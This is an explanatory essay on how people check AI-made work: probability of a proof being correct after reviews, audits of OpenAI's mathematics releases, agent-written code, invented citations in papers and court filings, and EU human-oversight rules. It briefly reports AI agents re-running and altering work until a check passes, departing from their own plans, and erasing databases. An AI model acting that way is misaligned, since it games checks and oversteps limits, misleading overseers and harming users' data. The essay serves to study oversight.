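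Suppose we run a second check with the same rates on those 115 proofs. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it passes about 90 of the correct proofs and 4 of the wrong ones, and a proof that passes both checks is correct with probability 96%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first check, it passes all 115 and the probability stays at 83%. Most real pairs of checks fall in between. For instance, if the second check passes about 90 of the correct proofs and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, the probability is 88%.

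The starting probability matters too. If only 20 of the 200 proofs had been correct, a pass would raise the probability from 10% to 35%, and a second independent pass would raise it to 71%. Many real checks are also weaker than this one. At the rates Nie and colleagues measured on research-level proofs, a pass from OSVerify would raise a 50% probability only to 69%.

A rejection counts for more than a pass here, because the check rejects 80% of wrong proofs and only 5% of correct ones. A proof that passes one independent check and fails another has a 23% chance of being correct, so a checker with this split result should find out which step led to the rejection.

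All of this assumes that the checker hears about every result. Suppose an author sends a proof to five independent reviewers and reports only an approval. If each reviewer passes a wrong proof 20% of the time, at least one of the five will pass it 67% of the time. Hearing that a reviewer approved the proof therefore raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to only 60%. The same thing can happen when an AI agent runs a check, changes the work and runs the check again until it passes.

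### What a second check adds in practice

An author's own review is a poor second check on a result. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), AI workers reviewed their own mathematical results and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the results that had passed and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the verifier may have been wrong about some of them, but when a review passes more than 99% of results, a pass is very weak evidence that any one result is correct.

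People also miss mistakes that a different kind of checker finds. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. Another seven translations were accurate, but the published theorems were false as written because each lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

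Checks can also agree because they all test the same easy-to-check property. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that agreement between tools is no evidence that the Lean file or statistics script they ran expresses what the author meant. If there is a 5% chance that a Lean statement expresses the wrong theorem, the chance is still 5% after six kernels have accepted the proof.

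Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before running any tool, and having each tool start from the original wording so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them. They also suggest changing one assumption and running the check again. For example, if a program has approved a nurses' rota, the checker can give one nurse two shifts in a row. If the program still approves the rota, it wasn't checking the rule against consecutive shifts, so its first approval was weaker evidence than it seemed.

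### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Within days the company had repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

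Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then. The three withdrawals also aren't separate failures, since they all stem from the same faulty construction. A referee who carefully approved one of the dependent papers, taking that construction as given, might have made no mistake in anything they read.

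Different people and programs had checked different things:

- **Lean** had checked some of the proofs. OpenAI counted 300 formalised main results among the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, as Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports. The other 58% had no computer-checked proof of their main result. OpenAI's repository warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".
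- **Kevin Buzzard** compared the Lean code with the papers. Without the 38 or so mismatches he found, Lean had checked the main theorem of roughly a third of the manuscripts.
- **Ying Xie** looked for reusable ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of papers, with a separate AI reading of each group. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, corrected some statements but did not certify the proofs or compile any Lean code. Xie also notes that the repository's own catalogue of formalisations gave their review status as "unchecked".
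- **An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study** gave advice on how to release the results, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That is useful, but it isn't a check of the mathematics. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

Someone who wants to use one of these papers therefore needs to know whether Lean checked its main theorem, whether anyone compared the statements, and which other manuscripts it depends on. They can't rely on a verdict about the release as a whole.

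### The audit of "Ten Advances"

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a single volume. Its previous collection was small enough for people to examine every result. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated them into Lean. A file released with the proofs lists twelve formal statements, so a reader checking the claims can start with those instead of the 249 pages. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed".

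Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 human-accountable reports on individual chapters. No confirmed serious error in a main result survived. But the reports vary a lot in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one report each. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates.

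Later research supported some of the results in other ways. Chapter 7 is about finding the point of a regular grid closest to a given point in *n* dimensions. OpenAI's result is that even getting within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest distance is hard for a computer. In a later paper, Song proves the same for a factor of almost *n*^(1/8). In a million dimensions, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. If a computer can't easily get within a factor of 5.6, it can't easily get within 1.04 either, so Song's theorem supports OpenAI's conclusion, provided both papers define the problem in the same way.

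In Chapter 4, OpenAI disproved a conjecture with an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou independently found one counterexample, with some AI assistance. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw, but Zhou's example doesn't confirm the infinite family.

Chapter 8, on the volume of certain convex shapes, remains the least settled. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete" and sensibly refuse to average the two recommendations into "moderate revision", because a reader needs to know which steps are in doubt.

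In Chapter 6 the reviewers made the mistake. An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki contributed, reported that a condition in a lemma was reversed. The condition used the probability of losing a round, written as the symbol for winning with a line over it, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the line. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and one could even have built a counterexample to that formula. The reviewers withdrew the objection and recorded why. Three AI critics given the same extracted text could easily have agreed on the same false objection, so a checker should check any objection about a sign or symbol against the original page.

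Sienicki and Sienicki describe confidence as cumulative: generation + formal checking + human reconstruction + independent reuse + public correction. This is a useful list of things to look for, but the items can't simply be added together. Generating a proof is no evidence that it is correct, and the other items check different things. Formal checking covers the Lean statement, while reuse may test only the one lemma that somebody needed. Sienicki and Sienicki also disclose that they organised the review project and wrote part of what they assess, which limits their audit.

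### Stating what has been checked

Authors can save later checkers a lot of work by stating what they have and haven't verified. Tianle Liu (2026) does this in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, a proof developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in about three days, plus a day of repairs.

The paper is about how many random steps it takes to make a rotation in *n* dimensions close to completely random. At each step, you pick two of the *n* axes at random and rotate the plane they span by a random angle. At least *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps are necessary (45 in ten dimensions), because specifying a rotation takes that many numbers and each step supplies only one random angle. The hard part, which takes up nearly all of the paper, is showing that a fixed multiple of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps is always enough.

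Liu reports checking the theorem's statement, the cited sources, the overall structure, the main reductions and how the parts depend on each other. No human has yet rederived all the "lengthy local" arguments line by line. A collaborator ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5, but Liu says these don't replace a human audit and calls the paper a preliminary proof report.

In Bassler's terms, Liu has surveyed the proof globally but not locally. Readers can infer that another review of the outline would add little and that the long calculations need attention. The statement would be even more useful if it named the lemmas, so that volunteers could divide them up.

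A status statement should also use words that match the evidence. Eigner and colleagues propose reserving "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate. Under their rules, a formula tried on a thousand numbers is "checked on examples", and a result that rests on approximate calculations is "numerically supported".

The committee member could write:

> I compared the main Lean statement with the official problem and followed its definitions back to Mathlib. Lean accepted the proof on my machine. I read 40 pages of the paper closely and know the outline of another 50. I have not checked the remaining 76 pages and do not vouch for any lemma in them.

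A colleague could rely on this for the theorem, and would know to look elsewhere before using a lemma from page 120.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that, even after a proof is written down, mathematicians come to believe the theorem only as other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work. Mistakes tend to come out along the way. They thought formal proofs that programs are correct would never go through this process because such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would want to read them.

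Even then, mathematicians didn't check every theorem this way. The same paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that they published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignored. The process worked best for results that people cared about.

Lean has answered part of the 1979 argument, because its kernel can check proofs too tedious for a person to read. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the result is worth using. This was still central to DeMillo and Lipton's objection to the 722 manuscripts in 2026. They argued that a company can't replace this process by publishing results faster than mathematicians can discuss them.

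Some mathematicians want to adapt the process to AI. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can report gaps, repair them, point out earlier work or certify that a proof looks correct. Trombetti has posted several AI-generated papers there without checking every detail. A public record of who checked what would have helped readers of OpenAI's release. But it would not create more readers, and a proof may go a year without an objection because nobody has looked at it.

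### Verified but not understood

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but considers this close to an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he argues that Lean automates the sceptic's refusal to accept a step without a reason. Mathematicians also turn this scepticism on their own ideas. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times will fail and learn why it can't, whereas a certificate from Lean would give them the conclusion without that attempt.

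De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be intelligible and something people can share, so passing a mechanical check is not enough. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but they argue that people can find and discuss those mistakes because they understand the argument.

The Lean community has in practice treated checking a proof and explaining it as separate jobs. In November it certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when no readable paper existed, and left the explanation for later. This fits David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. But Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper in that form. So both those who accept a formal check alone and those who also want an explanation can claim to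 be defending what "proof" has always meant. Nesterov also points out that people happily use chess programs whose strategy nobody can explain.

Tao framed the dispute more usefully in a talk in October 2026. He asked how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment produced by an AI system if no human understood how the system found it. In his example, the treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval.

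Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously want the treatment. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) answers that the worry is about what happens when something goes wrong and has little to do with anyone's state of mind. The AI system might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. And if a claim fails, nobody can say what it depended on or what else is now in doubt.

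The critics and Hullman both have a point, because they have different uses in mind. A patient who has run out of other options has little to lose if the trial was flawed. But a health service might want to give the same drug to millions of healthy people for thirty years to prevent cancer, and the trial tested neither healthy people nor thirty years of use. Someone who understood how the drug works could say what to expect and which side effects to watch for, which nobody could learn from the certificate or the trial result.

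An engineer who needs only to know that a formula holds can use a verified result without understanding its proof, but a mathematician who wants to extend the result needs the idea behind it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. Xie gives an early example, in which a lemma from one of the manuscripts also yields a new lower bound on the size of certain circuits, beyond the case that the manuscript covers. A certificate for the manuscript's main theorem would not have shown that the lemma was useful elsewhere.

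### When to stop

Another check is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the time and money it takes. A checker can estimate that loss by multiplying the chance that the work is wrong, the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, and the loss the mistake would cause.

Suppose a museum has an AI system translate a Latin inscription and starts with even odds that the translation is right. A Latinist charges £100 to check it, and passes 95% of correct translations and 20% of wrong ones. The museum can hire several Latinists who work independently. This is what each check can be expected to save, if all the earlier ones passed and false alarms cost nothing:

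| Where the translation will appear | Cost of a mistake | First check | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | £10 | £4 | under £2 | under £1 | under £1 |
| Printed guide | £2,000 | £800 | £278 | £68 | £15 |
| Bronze plaque | £10,000 | £4,000 | £1,391 | £340 | £74 |

The museum should put the translation on its website without paying for a check, and correct it if a visitor complains. It should pay for two checks for the printed guide and three for the plaque. The translation is the same each time, so nobody can tell whether it has been checked enough without knowing what it is for.

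Checkers rarely know these numbers, but rough estimates are often enough. If the first Latinist has caught everything that Latinists tend to catch, the second check is worth much less than £278, and the money might be better spent on an archaeologist who knows the site. A checker should also stop when no possible result of the next check would change the decision.

Some mistakes, such as giving a fatal dose of a drug, can't be undone. The average loss is a poor guide in these cases, because a small error in the estimated probability of a mistake can matter more than the effort of many checks. The checker should insist on several different kinds of check, and on review by somebody who understands the parts that the decision depends on.

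Making a mistake easier to undo often takes less work than checking again. The museum can hang a paper sign for a month before casting the bronze. Liu published the paper on random rotations as preliminary, so readers know not to build on it yet. A mistake also gets harder to undo as other work comes to depend on it. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts after a day with little trouble. If fifty mathematicians had used the faulty construction for a year, each would have had to work out which of their own results still held.

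The committee member would find it hard to get a million dollars back, and waiting a few more months would do mathematics almost no harm. Both are good reasons to delay the payment until other specialists have examined the statement and used the result. A mathematician who is only choosing what to work on next can act on much weaker evidence, because the worst outcome is some wasted weeks.

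## Checking AI-made work in software, science and law

Programmers, scientists and lawyers check AI-made work every week, usually against a deadline, whereas the prize committee can wait a few months while other specialists go through the proof. Each profession divides up the checking differently.

| | Software | Science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people check | Whether the program does what its users need | Whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether the cases in a court filing exist and support the argument |
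| Who checks | The developer, colleagues and automatic tests | The authors, then a few researchers who review the paper | The lawyer who signs the filing, then the opposing lawyer and the judge |
| What happens after a failure | The team restores the previous version, if it can | The journal corrects or retracts the paper, sometimes after others have relied on it | The judge may fine the lawyer, and the client may lose the case |

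### Why developers stop reading every line

In many software teams, a colleague reads each change before it goes into the program. Reviewers could keep up when people wrote all the code, but an AI agent writes code faster than anyone can read it carefully.

Agent-written code is also harder to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work at least once a week. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent a long time working out the code because an agent had written it. Others said they had to review everything again after each correction, since an agent that fixes one mistake may also change other parts of the program.

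If an agent delivers 2,000 lines in one piece and needs three rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads the whole piece after each round reads 8,000 lines. If the agent delivers ten pieces of 200 lines, and three of them need one correction each, the developer reads 2,600.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, show what experienced users do, but not how common each habit is. The developers were also giving their agents fairly small tasks, and larger ones would leave more to review.

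### What replaces reading

An online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over £50 and asks an agent to write the code. The shop can protect itself in several ways without reading all of it:

1. **Write a specification.** A customer orders goods for £60 and pays £45 after using a voucher. Someone at the shop has to decide whether this order gets free delivery, or the agent will decide.
2. **Have someone else write the tests.** Say the shop decides that the £45 counts, but the agent assumes it is the £60. If the agent also writes the tests, they will expect free delivery and the code will pass. A colleague who writes a test from the specification, without looking at the code, will expect a delivery charge, so the code will fail.
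3. **Make one small change at a time.** If the agent changes only the delivery rule and orders start to fail, the team knows where to look.
4. **Release it in stages.** The shop takes 100,000 orders a day and first gives the new code to 1% of customers. A bug that breaks one order in 500 will then spoil about two orders on the first day instead of 200. There is an 86% chance that it spoils at least one, which gives the team something to notice.
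5. **Keep a way back.** The team has the old version ready and can reinstall it within minutes.

A staged release reveals only the faults that somebody notices. Customers will complain if their orders fail, but probably not if they wrongly get free delivery. Reinstalling the old code also doesn't restore lost data, so the shop needs a backup that the agent can't reach. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

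The developers in the interviews already worked partly in this way. They broke tasks into pieces that they could test separately and agreed on a plan with the agent before it started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they reviewed the result they relied on four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
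- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The quality of the tests depends on who wrote them and what they were based on. Relying on the plan is riskier, because an agent can write a sensible plan and then not follow it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit", which was hardly a stronger check than skimming. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agents that share a blind spot will miss the same problems.

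### Does anyone still need to read the code?

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could treat the code as a complete black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and were certain that the specification matched what they wanted. When the requirements changed, they would update the tests and have the AI rewrite all the code.

There is a good case for running a program rather than relying on reading its code, because running it shows directly how it copes with 100,000 orders a day. For some programs, people can go further and prove that the code meets its specification, as with parts of lean-zip.

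Another developer in the same interviews reads and approves every line. Colleagues who connect their own programs to his code need him to know exactly how it works, and he can't tell them if he has only seen the test results. Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of. A test can show that a program accepts the right password, but the person writing the tests may not think to check whether the program also copies the password into a file that the whole office can open.

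This second developer also avoids the danger Spinellis describes of approving an AI-made change without understanding it. Reviewers therefore have to study code more deliberately than they used to, and they have more of it to study.

Developers can check some code more closely than other code. A developer who wanted only a demonstration let the agent "run wild", which is reasonable for a program that nobody will depend on. In the online shop, somebody should read the code that handles payments, passwords and deletion, because mistakes there are hard to undo and tests can easily miss them. The code that arranges the product photographs needs much less reading before release.

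### Checking an agent's work from its record

Many agents complete tasks on the web and return an answer with a record of the pages they visited and the steps they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find mistakes in such work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

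In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

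The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's record. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks, but people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable and still fail at one step, such as reading the price for the wrong day.

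For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this design, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, at 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.6.

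The design put a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks made people more confident. A list of requirements is still useful, but the checker should add the ticks. For the aquarium, that means opening the price page and finding the child's ticket.

### Invented references in science

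Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it usually asks a few researchers to review it. These reviewers have much more to read than they used to. According to The Decoder, submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Some reviewers now leave the job to AI. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026.

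The number of mistakes reviewers miss is hard to measure, but anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Language models sometimes invent references, and authors sometimes leave them in. For *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), the researchers built a program that searches for each reference in several databases and then on the web. They ignored small slips such as a wrong year, and counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or the listed authors were substantially wrong. By this standard, about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. The researchers also found such references in award-winning papers.

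The exact share of NeurIPS papers with invented references is uncertain. The Decoder reports that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found at least 100 invented references in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS papers, or about 1%. Reviewers missed many invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers and notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

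One NeurIPS paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that searches of the major databases found no such article. The title, names and journal all sound ordinary, so a reviewer has no reason to question this citation unless they are looking up every reference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They couldn't inspect each one, and some real references fail to match a database because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess as invented. In the preprint collection arXiv, the excess had reached 0.39% of references by August 2025. Across four large collections, they estimate that authors cited 146,932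 invented works in 2025.

Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem isn't limited to a few authors who fake all their references. Journals also removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

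A program can pick out suspicious references for a person to look up, but it shouldn't reject a paper by itself, because a suspicious reference isn't always invented. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, a search produced 464 possible invented references, but the researchers could confirm only 30, in 14 papers. They used strict criteria, so the real number may be higher.

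An invented reference shows that the authors never opened a source they cited. This is a good reason to check the rest of the paper more closely, although it doesn't show that the experiments are wrong. A real reference can also fail to support the sentence it follows, and someone has to read both to find out.

Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of the basic check at about four cents a paper for one conference, so checking all 4,841 NeurIPS papers at that rate would cost less than $200. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to look for invented references in future submissions.

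Other mistakes take more work to find and can do more harm. Naito recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major drug trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. The journal later retracted the paper. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that people may act on a paper before anyone finds its faults.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and language models invent those too. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings that deal with these invented decisions (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). It held about 712 rulings at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

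Charlotin's 2,184 decisions are those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, whether or not it imposed a penalty. In 885 of the American cases, that person had no lawyer. Another 587 involved lawyers, and the database records a professional sanction in 116 of them. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. These counts leave out false citations that went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many there were.

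One case in Ohio shows how an invented citation can come to light. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer was representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) gives the details:

1. The city asked the federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, and the lawyer filed a brief against this.
2. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases in the brief did not exist, and that some quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them.
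3. The court couldn't find the four cases either. It told the lawyer to provide copies or explain why that was impossible.
4. The lawyer filed 1,395 pages of case law. The four cases were not among them.
5. At a hearing, the lawyer offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names. When the judge asked about AI, the lawyer admitted having used it to draft the brief.

The court also found that the brief misrepresented seven real cases, and in October 2025 it imposed a $7,500 penalty. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended the lawyer indefinitely, partly over the brief and partly for other violations, including neglecting clients.

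Looking up the four case names before filing the brief would probably have taken a few minutes. The city's lawyers looked them up because they stood to gain from finding a mistake. A peer reviewer gains almost nothing by looking up a reference, which may help explain why so many invented references reach publication. But opposing lawyers and judges miss mistakes too. Naito describes a case in Georgia in which a trial judge relied on invented cases and a higher court later threw out the order.

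#### The rules that courts adopted

Courts disagree about whether they need new rules, since the lawyer who signs a filing is already responsible for it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one American state's new requirement that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement on a single firm for two years, after fining its lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practice before the court for six months.

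Several courts have treated hiding the mistake as worse than making it. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more open. A court in Oregon called it a coverup when someone deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had been cited to support. The payments in that case came to $110,204, which by Vaquill's count is the largest sum for an American case involving a lawyer. Scientists who find an invented reference in their own paper should likewise check the sentence that relied on it.

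Banning general chatbots would not solve the problem, because AI tools made for legal research also gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in research cited by UNC Law Library. Newer models' work may also take more work to check even when it contains fewer mistakes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that these models cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify.

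### Why people skip easy checks

Many people don't look up references, even though doing so isn't difficult. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 41.5% of researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% took no action when a reference looked suspicious.

The economics of checking offers a better explanation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts the falling cost of having AI do a job with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. A consultancy that can produce ten reports for the price of one still has to pay for ten checks. The economists Fahn and Li argue that firms reward output and provide too little checking. A manager can count the reports an employee finished this week, but not the mistakes that checking kept from reaching a client.

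Fines may be too small to change this. For example, a lawyer might need an hour, worth $300, to look up all the citations in a brief. When courts ordered American lawyers to pay, the median amount in Vaquill's count was $3,000. If 2% of the lawyer's unchecked briefs would contain an invented case, and courts noticed half of these, spending $300 of time checking each brief would save an average of only $30 in fines.

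The lawyer also risks a career, and the client may lose a case worth far more than the fine. Given those risks, the hour of checking is usually worthwhile. But the client, who has the most to lose, may not know that the lawyer skipped the check.

Searching a paper for invented references costs four cents, so a conference has little reason not to do it. Institutions may have to limit submissions of work that only people can judge. In 2026 arXiv began to allow each author only two submissions a month.

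Naito supports such limits with a simple model, in which the reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If the workload grows by 30% a year and reviewers are already fully occupied, doubling their number would leave them fully occupied again after only 2.6 years, so hiring alone may not be enough. The model has not been tested against real institutions, and a limit also delays honest researchers who have three papers ready.

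### Who answers for a mistake

When several people handle the same document, each may assume that someone else has checked it. Courts have begun to divide the blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware brief that cited invented authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but fined only two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility.

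A court in Chicago ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500 after a brief misrepresented the law fourteen times, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Making the firm pay makes sense because it decides how much time its lawyers have to check their work. The American Bar Association also puts part of the duty on managers, who must set clear policies on AI use.

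A software team or a laboratory can name one person who has to approve each result, but this achieves little unless that person has the time to check and the power to refuse. Naito uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they can't really control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Article 14 and the nominal reviewer

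Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, stop it or override its decisions, and stay aware of automation bias.

The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

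Naito mainly criticizes Article 14 for assuming that overseers have enough time. When the work exceeds what they can review, people keep approving decisions and reporting the usual numbers, so from the outside, the institution still seems to be working. A nominal reviewer can be worse than none, because a student who hears that a person checked an exam result is less likely to question it.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. Afterwards they said this was inefficient and they could not have finished.

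Many graders said they would instead start with unusual answers and those given no marks or full marks, because they expected the AI to make more mistakes there. One group would look for students who had failed because the AI was too strict. Some would choose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, but they could then miss important errors.

Several graders also said nobody had made their responsibilities clear. Two groups designed screens without a button for accepting each mark, so that overseers would not feel obliged to go through every answer. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of these ideas would help people find more errors.

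A university that wants its overseer to do more than sign off on the AI's marks could set a smaller, clearer task. For example, the overseer might have two hours to regrade every exam that failed by one or two marks, plus thirty others chosen at random. If more than three of the AI's marks were wrong, the university would hold back all the results until people had regraded the exams.

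## Teaching people to check

Most people learn to judge work by doing it. A university's overseer can regrade exams because they have spent years writing and marking exam answers. A young lawyer learns which arguments fail by drafting briefs, and a programmer learns what bugs look like by making them. AI systems now do much of this work, so future checkers may get less practice.

Doing and checking overlap especially closely in mathematics. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, point out that people writing a proof keep checking the parts they have finished, and people checking one often have to prove small steps the author left out.

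### How well students recognise a proof

Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates who had recently started a course on writing proofs. Each spent about an hour on the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3. They judged four arguments that earlier students had written for it, only one of which was a proof.

One of the faulty arguments starts from *n* = 3*m* and reaches *n*² = 3(3*m*²). This shows that if *n* is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*², which is the theorem the wrong way round. Replacing 3 with 4 exposes the problem, because the same reasoning still works but the theorem becomes false (2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 isn't).

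On first reading, only two of the eight students rejected this argument. One student liked it and found it clearer than the other arguments. The students mostly checked line by line and noticed slips in notation, but missed that the argument proved the wrong thing.

Across the four arguments, 46% of the first judgments were correct. Selden and Selden remark that the students might have done about as well by guessing. This comparison is slightly harsh, because students could also say they were unsure. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 15 times out of 23.

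By the end of the interview, 81% of the judgments were correct. The interviewer had asked questions such as where a letter in the argument came from, without revealing which argument was a proof. Wrong judgments fell only from eight to six, so part of the improvement came because "unsure" was no longer accepted as an answer. But seven students now rejected the argument that ran in the wrong direction.

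The study had only eight students and no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from rereading the arguments. Still, the students did find some of the mistakes they had missed at first.

Proving the theorem first also seems to have helped. Only the two students who had proved it themselves before judging the arguments recognised that the faulty argument proved the reverse. However, one of them misread another argument, apparently because it resembled her own failed first attempt.

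### Self-explanation training

If students miss mistakes because they read too superficially, a short lesson in reading might help. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested one that works with any proof. After each line, the reader does four things:

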